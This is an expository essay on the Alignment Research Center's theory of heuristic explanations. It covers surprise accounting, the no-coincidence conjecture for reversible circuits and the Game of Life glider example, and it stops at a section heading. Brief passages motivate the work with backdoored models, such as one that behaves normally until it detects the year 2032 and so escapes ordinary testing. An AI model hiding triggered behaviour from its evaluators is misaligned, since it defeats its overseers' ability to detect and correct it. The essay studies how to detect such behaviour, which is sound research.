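# Training history as an explanation: does everything that optimization produces have an efficient explanation?

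## The claim and its terms

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training algorithm starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to lower a measure of error called the loss. The trained network behaves in ways that almost no random setting of the weights would produce, and usually nobody can say how the weights produce this behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of AI safety, holds that any such behavior has an explanation. It also hopes, with less confidence, that an algorithm observing the training run could produce the explanation using about as much computation as the training itself.

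*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, 2022) describes a network that predicts what a set of security cameras will film over the next hour. The cameras film a diamond in a vault, and on ordinary days the network predicts that the diamond will stay in the picture. This prediction is very specific, because an image of a diamond is a pattern across millions of pixels, the views from different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. Why does the network make such a specific prediction?

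There are at least three true answers to why a network predicts that a diamond will stay put. The first is that training favored this prediction, since diamonds stayed put in the training footage and the updates pushed the weights toward predicting that. The second is that these particular weights compute the prediction, perhaps through a simple model of objects that persist, or perhaps through a detailed model of light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The third is the training record, which consists of the random starting weights, the clips in order, the updates, and the resulting weights. The first answer is equally true of two networks that make the correct prediction in different ways, so it cannot distinguish them. An account of the weights could, but how much the record adds is less obvious.

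ARC's position contains three claims that can come apart:

- An explanation of the regularity exists.
- An algorithm can find it at about the cost of training the network.
- The explanation predicts what the network will do on new inputs.

In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an "explanation" is a string in some formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as unreadable to a person. An algorithm called the estimator takes the network and the explanation and outputs an estimate of some quantity, such as the network's average output. Most interpretability research aims for an account that a human can follow, usually of part of a network. ARC wants a complete account and doesn't require that a human be able to follow it.

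Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. His evidence that explanations exist is the record of mathematics and physics. People simulate billiard balls or count primes, the result surprises them, and in essentially every case somebody eventually understands it well enough to derive roughly the observed numbers. Machine learning has no such record yet. For example, GPT-5.6 solves most random math problems drawn from a simple distribution, but nobody can derive its success rate from its weights. On the difficulty of finding explanations, Christiano argues that mathematicians both found and explained their phenomena by hand, so gradient descent (the standard training method) might also be able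 to explain the phenomena it finds. This inference seems weaker, because some explanations took centuries to find, and the fact that people eventually found them is little evidence of how hard they were to find.

For safety, the claim matters mostly because of rare behavior. The usual way to estimate how often a model misbehaves is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, and ARC points out that sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to estimate it, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million runs in all. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves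 normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing in earlier years might never reveal this, but an explanation of the weights might. So far this is a hope. In Hilton's experiments on language models of one to four layers, methods that examined the internals beat naive sampling but lost to more sophisticated black-box methods.

### Weights, seed and training history

Randomness enters a training run through the starting weights and the order of the data. A string of random bits, called the seed, determines both. Given the seed, the data and the training program, the rest of the run is deterministic, so ARC treats a training algorithm as a function from seeds to weights. The training history is the full record of a run: the seed, the data in order, and every update to the weights.

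Anyone who holds this record can replay the run and obtain a network with identical weights, so the record fully accounts for where the network came from. But a replay produces only the weights, which the network's owner already had. Suppose the owner of the vault network wants to know how often it will predict an undisturbed diamond during a type of burglary that never occurred in the training footage. The record contains no such burglary, so the owner still has to run the network on examples of it. A replay therefore doesn't predict how the network will behave, and a history becomes an explanation in ARC's sense only if somebody can turn it into something an estimator can use. ARC's train-and-explain conjecture is that an algorithm running alongside the training can do so.

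In 2022 ARC distinguished two of the answers about the diamond. "The network was trained to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay put" is a teleological explanation, which appeals to what the training process was for. The other kind uses the weights and the distribution of inputs to explain why this computation yields this pattern. ARC argued that an explanation of the second kind should always be possible without mention of training, because the weights "screen off" the training process. This term from probability theory means here that once one knows the weights, knowing how they arose changes nothing about what the network will output.

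This is right, but it only addresses whether an explanation exists, not how hard it is to find. Suppose someone makes a large number by multiplying two primes. The number alone determines its factors, so knowing how it was made adds no information about them. But a person who watched the multiplication already knows the factors, while a person who sees only the product has to find them, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Training might be like this. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC expects to have to build the explanation in parallel with training, partly to account for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a special input triggers).

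### The presumption of independence

ARC considers proof, the obvious candidate for an explanation, too strict for large networks. A proof that a network is accurate has to bound the worst case of every interaction between its parts, including those unrelated to the behavior. It therefore has to establish a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. A heuristic explanation instead gives a best guess based on the structure people have identified so far, and any other structure is presumed absent until somebody identifies it.

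Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, made this more exact. Suppose one wants the average of a product $XY$ and knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. The default guess is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Their main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. They are not quite independent, since $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is. Correcting for the known dependencies raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved this estimate, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

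A small circuit shows the whole procedure. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and consider

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

Each half outputs 1 a quarter of the time. Treating the halves as independent gives an estimate of $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$ for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because only one of the eight possible inputs, all ones, gives a 1. The estimate is wrong because both halves read $x_2$. When the left half outputs 1, $x_2$ must be 1, so the right half depends only on $x_3$, which is 1 half the time. That gives $1/4 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. The explanation is the short piece of advice "both halves read $x_2$", which corrects the estimate and accounts for the discrepancy. Sampling enough inputs would also give an estimate close to 1/8, but it would not show that the halves share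 $x_2$.

A shared input can also make an estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit in which two AND gates with a common input feed a final gate that outputs 1 only when the two disagree. Treating every gate as independent gives a 30/64 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, because the common input makes the AND gates agree more often than they would if they were independent.

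Such estimates are defeasible, meaning that newly found structure can overturn them. The twin-prime reasoning applies word for word to pairs $(x, x+1)$ and predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. This is wrong because one number in each pair is even. A heuristic explanation is therefore only as reliable as the search for structure was thorough. Even a valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. If three unknown quantities are each $+1$ or $-1$, the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is $+1$ raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, which is closer to the original guess.

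The foundations are also incomplete. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no estimator with all six. A researcher who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC concluded in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* that the project could not deliver the single language for statistical and logical arguments that it had promised. This doubt is compatible with accepting the circuit and twin prime examples, since one formalism may not cover all the cases between them.

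ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of a computation, but concedes that it has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule, given in 2026, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that takes $n$-bit inputs, where the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. The network is run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because it has checked only a hundred of the $2^n$ inputs and has no structural reason to extend the result to the others. ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it receives that explanation. The rule looks perverse when the tests are representative, but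 it makes more sense for a network that might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

A mechanistic estimate can be poor. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post on a collection of very small networks, notes that if a model has to pick one of ten numbers, guessing that it is right 10% of the time counts as a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a better method, which estimates the average output of a simple type of network with random weights without running the network. This method is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide.

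### Coincidences and their price in bits

The belief that explanations exist at all comes from mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are so sure that the digits of pi behave like random digits in the long run, with each digit appearing a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. No proof is in sight, and nobody has even ruled out that every digit beyond some point is 0 or 1. Gowers's answer rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason.

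A permanent bias in the digits would be such a coincidence, so it would need a reason. Trillions of digits have shown no sign of one, and it is hard to imagine what it could be. A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* mentions Chebyshev's bias, the tendency of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this bias, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

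Gowers also suggests that, on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to explain. This would support the claim about efficiency, but one of his examples counts against it. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ lies within a trillionth of a whole number, and a short computer search over similar expressions would find it. It is this close because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are tiny, but that explanation depends on advanced number theory.

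ARC extends the principle to neural networks by treating a trained network's low loss as the outrageous coincidence, since a random network comes nowhere near it. But Gowers limits his principle to statements that are sufficiently natural, and links naturalness to how few arbitrary constants a statement needs. A statement about a particular trained network contains all of its weights. Those weights also come from a search, and a long enough search will find coincidences that have no reason behind them. To account for this search, Hilton counts a coincidence as outrageous only if it is too improbable to have arisen by chance even after all the selection that went into it. By that standard, a network needs an explanation if it gets far more answers right than its weights could store one by one, but may not need one if it has only memorized a short list. ARC found that only some researchers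 share its intuition here, which is partly why it proposed a formal conjecture about circuits that could turn out false.

ARC uses surprise accounting to measure selection and explanation on one scale. An event of probability $p$ has $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The total for a phenomenon is the surprise of the explanation itself (how many things in it just happened to work out) plus the surprise that remains once one has the explanation, and a lower total is better.

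ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs that looks random and outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output counts as a coin flip, or one bit of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds one bit to the explanation and removes about 150 bits of surprise. The circuit also has two halves that read the same inputs, and its NOT gates follow a pattern across the halves. Noticing this adds 15 more bits to the explanation and by itself removes almost no surprise. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together, these patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

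| What the explanation includes | Bits spent on it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND with OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Barring a coincidence, no better explanation can bring the total below 23, because the circuit has no further structure to find. Its designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. ARC generalizes this into a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon, there is no reason to expect one. Under this rule, when a network has memorized a set of facts, a lookup table of those facts is a good enough explanation if no account of how the network generalizes gives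 a lower total.

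## Reversible circuits: does every surprising property have a short explanation?

Whether explanations exist is a separate question from how training finds structure, and it can be studied without training. To do so, ARC turned Gowers's no-coincidence principle into a formal conjecture about circuits, which are logic gates joined by wires. Circuits are useful here because one can define a random circuit exactly and then calculate how surprising a given behavior would be.

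The conjecture is about circuits built only from reversible gates, which are gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Such a circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output, so it shuffles the set of all possible inputs.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits and outputs $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros has an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. ARC conjectures that there is an algorithm $V$, the verifier, that receives a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, runs in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

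- For every circuit $C$ with property $P$, some advice string $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

The advice is the explanation, and the 99% condition rules out a verifier that accepts everything. $V$ may accept some circuits that lack $P$, as long as they are rare among random circuits, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. ARC suspects that the advice only needs to be slightly longer than the circuit's description.

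ARC's suggested random circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. Each gate takes three wires, assigned at random, and applies one of the $8! = 40{,}320$ reversible functions on three bits. The choice of gates can matter, although ARC doubts that the details matter much if the circuit is deep enough. One commenter pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output. No such circuit has $P$, so the conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits, because a verifier could reject all of them.

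### How unlikely the property is

Suppose a random reversible circuit behaves like a truly random shuffle. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, because the other $2n$ bits are free. Each of them has an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, and these events are approximately independent. The probability that none of them happens is therefore about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

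With $n = 10$ the circuit has 30 wires, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating $P$, so one would expect about 1,024 violations. The probability of no violations is about $10^{-445}$.

The actual share of circuits with $P$ differs from this estimate. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones, and ARC's random procedure will occasionally produce that circuit. At $n = 20$ the procedure can produce fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits, while $e^{-2^n}$ is about $10^{-455{,}000}$, so luck alone should produce no circuit with $P$. Since such circuits exist, ARC infers that each has some structure responsible for the property. This inference fails at $n = 10$, where there are more than $10^{4{,}600}$ circuits and many should have $P$ by luck. That is consistent with the conjecture, because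 a polynomial time limit only constrains the verifier as $n$ grows, and for small $n$ the verifier can try every input.

The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits resemble random shuffles, which nobody has fully proved. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a limited version for circuits whose gates act on neighboring wires. For any small number $k$ of distinct inputs, the outputs are distributed almost exactly like $k$ distinct random strings. It is still only a conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish such a circuit from a random shuffle, which is a stronger claim.

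$k = 2$ is enough to show that $P$ is rare. The average number of violations is $2^n$. If any two outputs are nearly independent, the variance is also at most about $2^n$, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of zero violations by about $2^n/(2^n)^2 = 2^{-n}$. This bound is far weaker than $e^{-2^n}$, but it addresses a concern Hilton raised. If $P$ turned out not to be rare, Hilton wrote, calling it an outrageous coincidence would make no sense, and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

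### Two formulations that failed

ARC first considered circuits with $n$ inputs and one output, where the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. But a verifier needs no advice for this property, because it can run the circuit on twenty random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A circuit with the property always passes, while a circuit that behaves like a random function passes about one time in a million.

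ARC then tried circuits with $2n$ inputs and $n$ outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling can't reliably distinguish these from circuits that behave randomly, which output all zeros on only about one in $2^n$ inputs. A verifier that tries a few thousand inputs would almost certainly find no all-zeros output from either kind.

Both formulations were also flawed because ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it often erases the difference between two inputs, and no later gate can restore that difference. In some natural distributions of deep circuits, most circuits output the same value regardless of the input. A circuit that always outputs 1 is then unsurprising and needs no special explanation. ARC settled on reversible gates because they never erase such differences.

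### Why 99% and not 100%

The 99% condition makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. The claim is that two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP, are the same. In NP, every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. For example, an ordinary circuit with one output is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1, and that input is the certificate. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is a coNP question, and nobody knows of short certificates for "yes" that work for every unsatisfiable circuit. Most complexity theorists think there are none, which would mean that NP and coNP are different.

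Whether a circuit has $P$ is also a coNP question, because a single violating input shows that it doesn't. ARC shows that it is coNP-hard, meaning that one can translate every coNP question into it. Take any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ inputs and one output, divide the $3n$ wires into blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, and define

$$C'(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}(x,y,z) & \text{if } D(x)=1\\ (x,y,\overline{z}) & \text{if } D(x)=0\end{cases}$$

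where $\overline{z}$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. This is reversible, since $x$ passes through unchanged and anyone who sees the output can compute $D(x)$ and undo the flip.

Property $P$ concerns the inputs where $z$ is all zeros. For such an input, the output ends in $n$ zeros if $D(x)=1$, which violates $P$, and in $n$ ones if $D(x)=0$. So $P$ holds exactly when $D$ outputs 0 on every input, that is, when $D$ is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here, but "unsatisfiable" is what supports ARC's claim of coNP-hardness. For example, if $D$ is "$x_1$ AND $x_2$", the input with $x = 11$ and $z = 00$ comes out unchanged, so $P$ fails. If $D$ is "$x_1$ AND NOT $x_1$", every input with $z = 00$ comes out ending in 11, so $P$ holds.

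Building $C'$ from small reversible gates takes some care because computing $D$ requires scratch wires that must return to their original values. Scratch wires also complicate the related problem of deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent. Jordan showed in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* that this problem is among the hardest in coNP even when the comparison includes the scratch wires.

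If the verifier never accepted a circuit that lacks $P$, the advice would be a short certificate that $P$ holds. Every coNP question translates into one about $P$, so each would have short certificates for "yes" answers, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, an error-free verifier exists. ARC's researchers also believe that the classes differ, so their conjecture depends on allowing the verifier some errors.

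ARC illustrates why $V$ must sometimes err with a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and has no discernible structure on the other $2n$. Among inputs ending in $n$ zeros, only $n$ of those $2n$ bits can vary, so there are only $2^n$ separate chances to violate $P$. The probability of no violation is about $(1-2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx 1/e$, or 37%. $V$ has to accept the circuits of this kind that have $P$. If their only identifiable structure is that the first $n$ bits stay unchanged, $V$ will also accept the 63% that don't have $P$. Circuits of this kind are so rare that the 99% condition still holds when $V$ accepts them.

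In surprise accounting, that observation reduces the surprise at $n = 10$ from about 1,480 bits to 1.4, but does not establish whether the circuit has $P$. Advice in the conjecture's sense can therefore make a property unsurprising without predicting what the circuit will do on an input that hasn't been tested.

### Reducing the verifier's errors

The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary, and a natural test of the conjecture is to raise the figure and see whether anything implausible follows. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed how to raise it with an extra assumption. He works with a slightly weaker conjecture, in which the verifier rejects 99% of the circuits that lack $P$.

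A circuit is a false positive if it lacks $P$ but some advice makes $V$ accept it. Deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is in NP, because the advice and an input that violates $P$ together form a certificate. Deciding whether a circuit lacks $P$ is NP-complete, so an efficient translation $f$ can turn any circuit $C$ into a circuit $f(C)$ that lacks $P$ exactly when $C$ is a false positive. De Bona's new verifier takes advice for both $C$ and $f(C)$ and accepts only if $V$ accepts both.

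If $C$ has $P$, it is not a false positive, so $f(C)$ has $P$ too and advice exists for both. If $C$ is a false positive, $f(C)$ lacks $P$, and the new verifier might catch it at this point. De Bona's assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity, is that one can choose the translation so that at least some fixed fraction $\delta$ of the false positives get caught. After $m$ rounds the error rate is at most

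$$0.01\,(1-\delta)^m$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, 88 rounds bring the error rate below one in a million. But if the translation takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, each round can double the exponent in the verifier's running time, so 88 rounds could multiply the exponent by $2^{88}$. The running time is still technically polynomial for any fixed error rate.

The assumption might also fail if the translated circuits all keep the misleading structure that caused $V$'s original error. De Bona considers this unlikely, because translating by way of an unrelated problem would probably destroy that structure.

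De Bona thinks the amplified version should lower one's confidence in the original, and he is inclined to think the conjecture false. Hilton replied that the amplified version seemed plausible to him because the resources it requires grow so fast, so deriving it wouldn't significantly lower his confidence. Another respondent from ARC said that a version whose resource requirements grew only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, would be more damaging. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so the errors could then be eliminated, making the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The respondent doubted that there was an easy proof of such a version. De Bona's result doesn't come close to one, so it seems to be weak evidence against the conjecture.

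### Random neural networks as a test bed

Reversible circuits are quite different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks to use in their place. A property can be a coincidence in the required sense only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, which depends on the activation function.

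Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through an activation function $\sigma$. Consider two different inputs, and let $k$ be the correlation between the sums that they produce at some layer. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation at the next layer depends only on $k$ and $\sigma$. If $k = 0$, the next correlation is

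$$\frac{\langle\sigma(z)\rangle^2}{\langle\sigma(z)^2\rangle}$$

where the brackets denote an average over a standard normal variable $z$. Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated only if $\sigma$ averages to zero.

The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this test because its outputs are never negative. Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after one layer and about 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising toward 1 with more layers. So a deep random ReLU network responds to different inputs in nearly the same way, much as ARC's deep random circuits collapsed to constants. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ from ReLU solves the problem. The S-shaped function tanh needs no correction, because its positive and negative values cancel.

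The activation function must also be nonlinear. The function $\sigma(z) = z$ averages to zero but leaves every correlation unchanged, so similar inputs stay similar however deep the network is. When $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages to zero, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, within a standard approximation for wide networks, the networks with such a $\sigma$ are exactly those whose outputs become nearly independent.

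They offer such networks as a test bed because they are closer to real AI systems than reversible circuits are. However, their result leaves a dependence between outputs that shrinks only polynomially with the network's size, while for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The networks might have to be exponentially wide to match the circuits.

Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $n$ outputs. The property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As printed, this property isn't rare. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so if the outputs on different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and reject 99% of random networks. This looks like an easily fixed mistake in the parameters. If the property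 concerned only half of the outputs, the expected number of violations would be $2^{n/2}$, and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They think if ARC's conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This inference seems too strong, since a single family of exceptions would make the conjecture false even if those exceptions were rare.

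### Can something be true for no reason?

The most basic objection in the online discussion was that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton (a grid of cells that follow simple rules) stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no shorter explanation than the run itself. The objector also cited Gödel's theorem that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs.

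Hilton answered with his allowance for selection. If ten bits are enough to specify a possibility that ought to occur 1% of the time, there are about a thousand such possibilities, so around ten should occur, and none of the ten needs a reason. An automaton stopping after 100 steps is such a fact. Property $P$, however, is so improbable that, for large $n$, we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. As for Gödel's theorem, the length of the shortest proof doesn't settle the matter, because the advice doesn't have to be a proof. This reply is correct, but it only explains why the objector's examples are not counterexamples.

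The notes *refuting NCP*, an outsider's informal attempt to refute the principle, run into a similar difficulty. Random logical formulas with enough clauses are almost always unsatisfiable, although the known kinds of proof that a particular formula is unsatisfiable are usually exponentially long. A simple estimate of the number of solutions already predicts that the formulas will be unsatisfiable, so this isn't surprising. A counterexample needs a property that such an estimate predicts will almost never occur, and the notes don't find one.

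There is a little direct evidence for the conjecture. ARC's researchers report that when they sampled small reversible circuits with property $P$, the structure that explained it was immediately obvious. They concede that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits, and one of them wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

### What a refutation would take

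To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time verifier either accepts too many random circuits or rejects some circuit with $P$ whatever advice it is given. One commenter noticed that it would not work to construct an infinite family of circuits, prove that they all have $P$, and show that no short advice exists for them. The proof that the family has $P$ could serve as the advice. ARC's researchers replied that a refutation could still prove that a wrongly rejected circuit exists for every verifier without identifying it.

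An unconditional refutation of the conjecture would also prove a major theorem. If NP equaled coNP, an error-free verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. As De Bona points out, refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. That would imply that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly, which computer scientists have tried to prove for half a century. A more realistic refutation would rest on an unproved assumption that most of them already accept.

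ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, which means nobody could prove or disprove it from those axioms. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has $P$ by pure luck. The estimate above makes such a circuit extremely unlikely, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that none exists. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works.

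### From circuits to trained networks

ARC would treat a refutation as a possible reason to stop believing that neural networks are explainable and to change research direction. But the conjecture covers every circuit with $P$, including circuits that no training process would ever reach, so a refutation might depend on those circuits and not apply to trained networks. If the conjecture is true, that would not show that neural networks are explainable either, because it concerns only one property of one kind of circuit. Replacing $P$ with low loss would not extend it to neural networks, because a verifier could check low loss by running the network on a sample, the same flaw that made ARC's first formulation fail.

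The conjecture also doesn't limit how hard the advice can be to find, since the verifier is given it. ARC's plan as of June 2026 requires much more, because the advice has to come out of the training run and be good enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. ARC would then optimize the model to lower that estimate.

An explanation could exist but be infeasible to find from the result alone, as with the product of two primes. Suppose someone uses secret random choices to build a circuit that is guaranteed to have $P$, and scrambles it so that no efficient algorithm can tell it from a random circuit. The secret choices and a proof that the method works are valid advice, and a verifier can check the choices by rebuilding the circuit. But no efficient algorithm can find any valid advice from the circuit alone, because finding it would distinguish the circuit from nearly all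 random ones.

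## Gliders in the Game of Life: can an explanation be found as cheaply as the structure?

Someone who watched the builder of such a circuit work would already have the advice, and ARC hopes that an explainer, an algorithm that follows a training run, has the same advantage. But the builder knows why the circuit has its property. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, and the record of the run doesn't include the reason a particular change to the weights helped. Some algorithm still has to search for that reason, so the efficiency claim depends on how much computation the search takes.

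In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano argued that the search for an explanation should take no more compute than finding and running the model. He also considered this search the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because he had no simple intuitive reason why it should be feasible.

### From random search to gradient descent

The argument assumes an exact definition of "explanation" and an algorithm that scores candidate explanations quickly. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, like finding a good network.

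Suppose explanations are no larger than the networks they explain. Christiano's example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the regularity that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together. Searching all possible explanations with 175 billion parameters would take no longer than searching all possible networks of that size. In a smaller case, if 30 bits specify a network and 25 bits specify an explanation, there are about a billion possible networks and 34 million possible explanations.

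Comparing sizes works for an exhaustive search with only one good network and one good explanation. For a random search, we should instead compare how rare good explanations and good networks are. If one in a thousand of the 30-bit networks performs well, a random search finds one after about a thousand tries, while finding a unique 25-bit explanation still takes tens of millions. In terms of surprise accounting, the explanation must use no more bits than the selection that produced the network.

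Nobody trains large networks by random search, so Christiano next considers local search, which tries small random changes to a network and keeps those that lower the loss. The bound now has to hold at every step. Given a good explanation of the network at step $N$, it must be possible to reach a good explanation at step $N+1$ with a change to the explanation no larger than the change to the network. If one in ten thousand random changes improves the network, the explainer is allowed about ten thousand attempts to update its explanation.

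This condition is stricter than a limit on the explanation's final size. An explanation might be short at the start and end of training but still need a complete rewrite in the middle, when a small change to the weights connects parts that previously had no effect. But the explainer begins with random weights, for which a default estimate is often good, and then only has to update the explanation as training changes the weights.

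Instead of trying random changes, gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and then adjusts all the weights together. Christiano concedes that this is harder to analyze, but thinks it very plausible that anyone who can handle local search can handle gradient descent too. This is the least supported step. Gradient descent is much faster than local search because it computes which way to move billions of weights at once. To keep pace, the explainer would need a score for explanations that gives equally detailed guidance, and ARC doesn't yet have one that works for trained networks in general.

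### Two sensors and a glider

Christiano himself gives a counterexample to the assumption that explanations are smaller than models. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a regularity in what happens on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and then the explanation would need more bits than the rules. Such patterns can get arbitrarily large.

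In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2022), imagines scientists who observe a Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires at every step when its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the rules and can't see the rest of the grid. They notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the two were independent, this combination would occur on 0.0001% of steps, but it occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

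The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, a glider reappears every four steps, shifted one cell across and one cell down. It therefore takes 100 steps to cover the 25 cells from A to B. The scientists suspect that some object travels between the sensors, but they don't know what it is made of. They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and the model reproduces the surprising frequency. Christiano supposes that the model does this by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and simulating 1,000 steps. The scientists then need to explain their own model.

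The simplest estimate treats all cells as independent at every step. It starts with 10% of cells alive and correctly predicts 5% after one step. For the second step it predicts about 0.75%, which is much too low because live cells have clustered together by then. After that it predicts that nearly all live cells die. The more important problem is that the estimate treats the sensors as independent, so it can't account for the correlation between them.

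A better estimate includes the case where a glider sets off A and then B. The random starting grid contains a glider at a given location with a probability of about 0.004%. This figure seems to be the chance that five particular cells are all alive, $0.1^5 = 0.001\%$, multiplied by the four shapes a glider takes as it moves. If the glider is on the right diagonal and nothing blocks its path, A fires, and B fires 100 steps later. The predicted rate is then about 0.004% of steps, which is forty times the rate under independence but less than half the true rate. Christiano says this estimate is still not very good and notes that it leaves out gliders that form after the start.

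### When the explanation is larger than the rules

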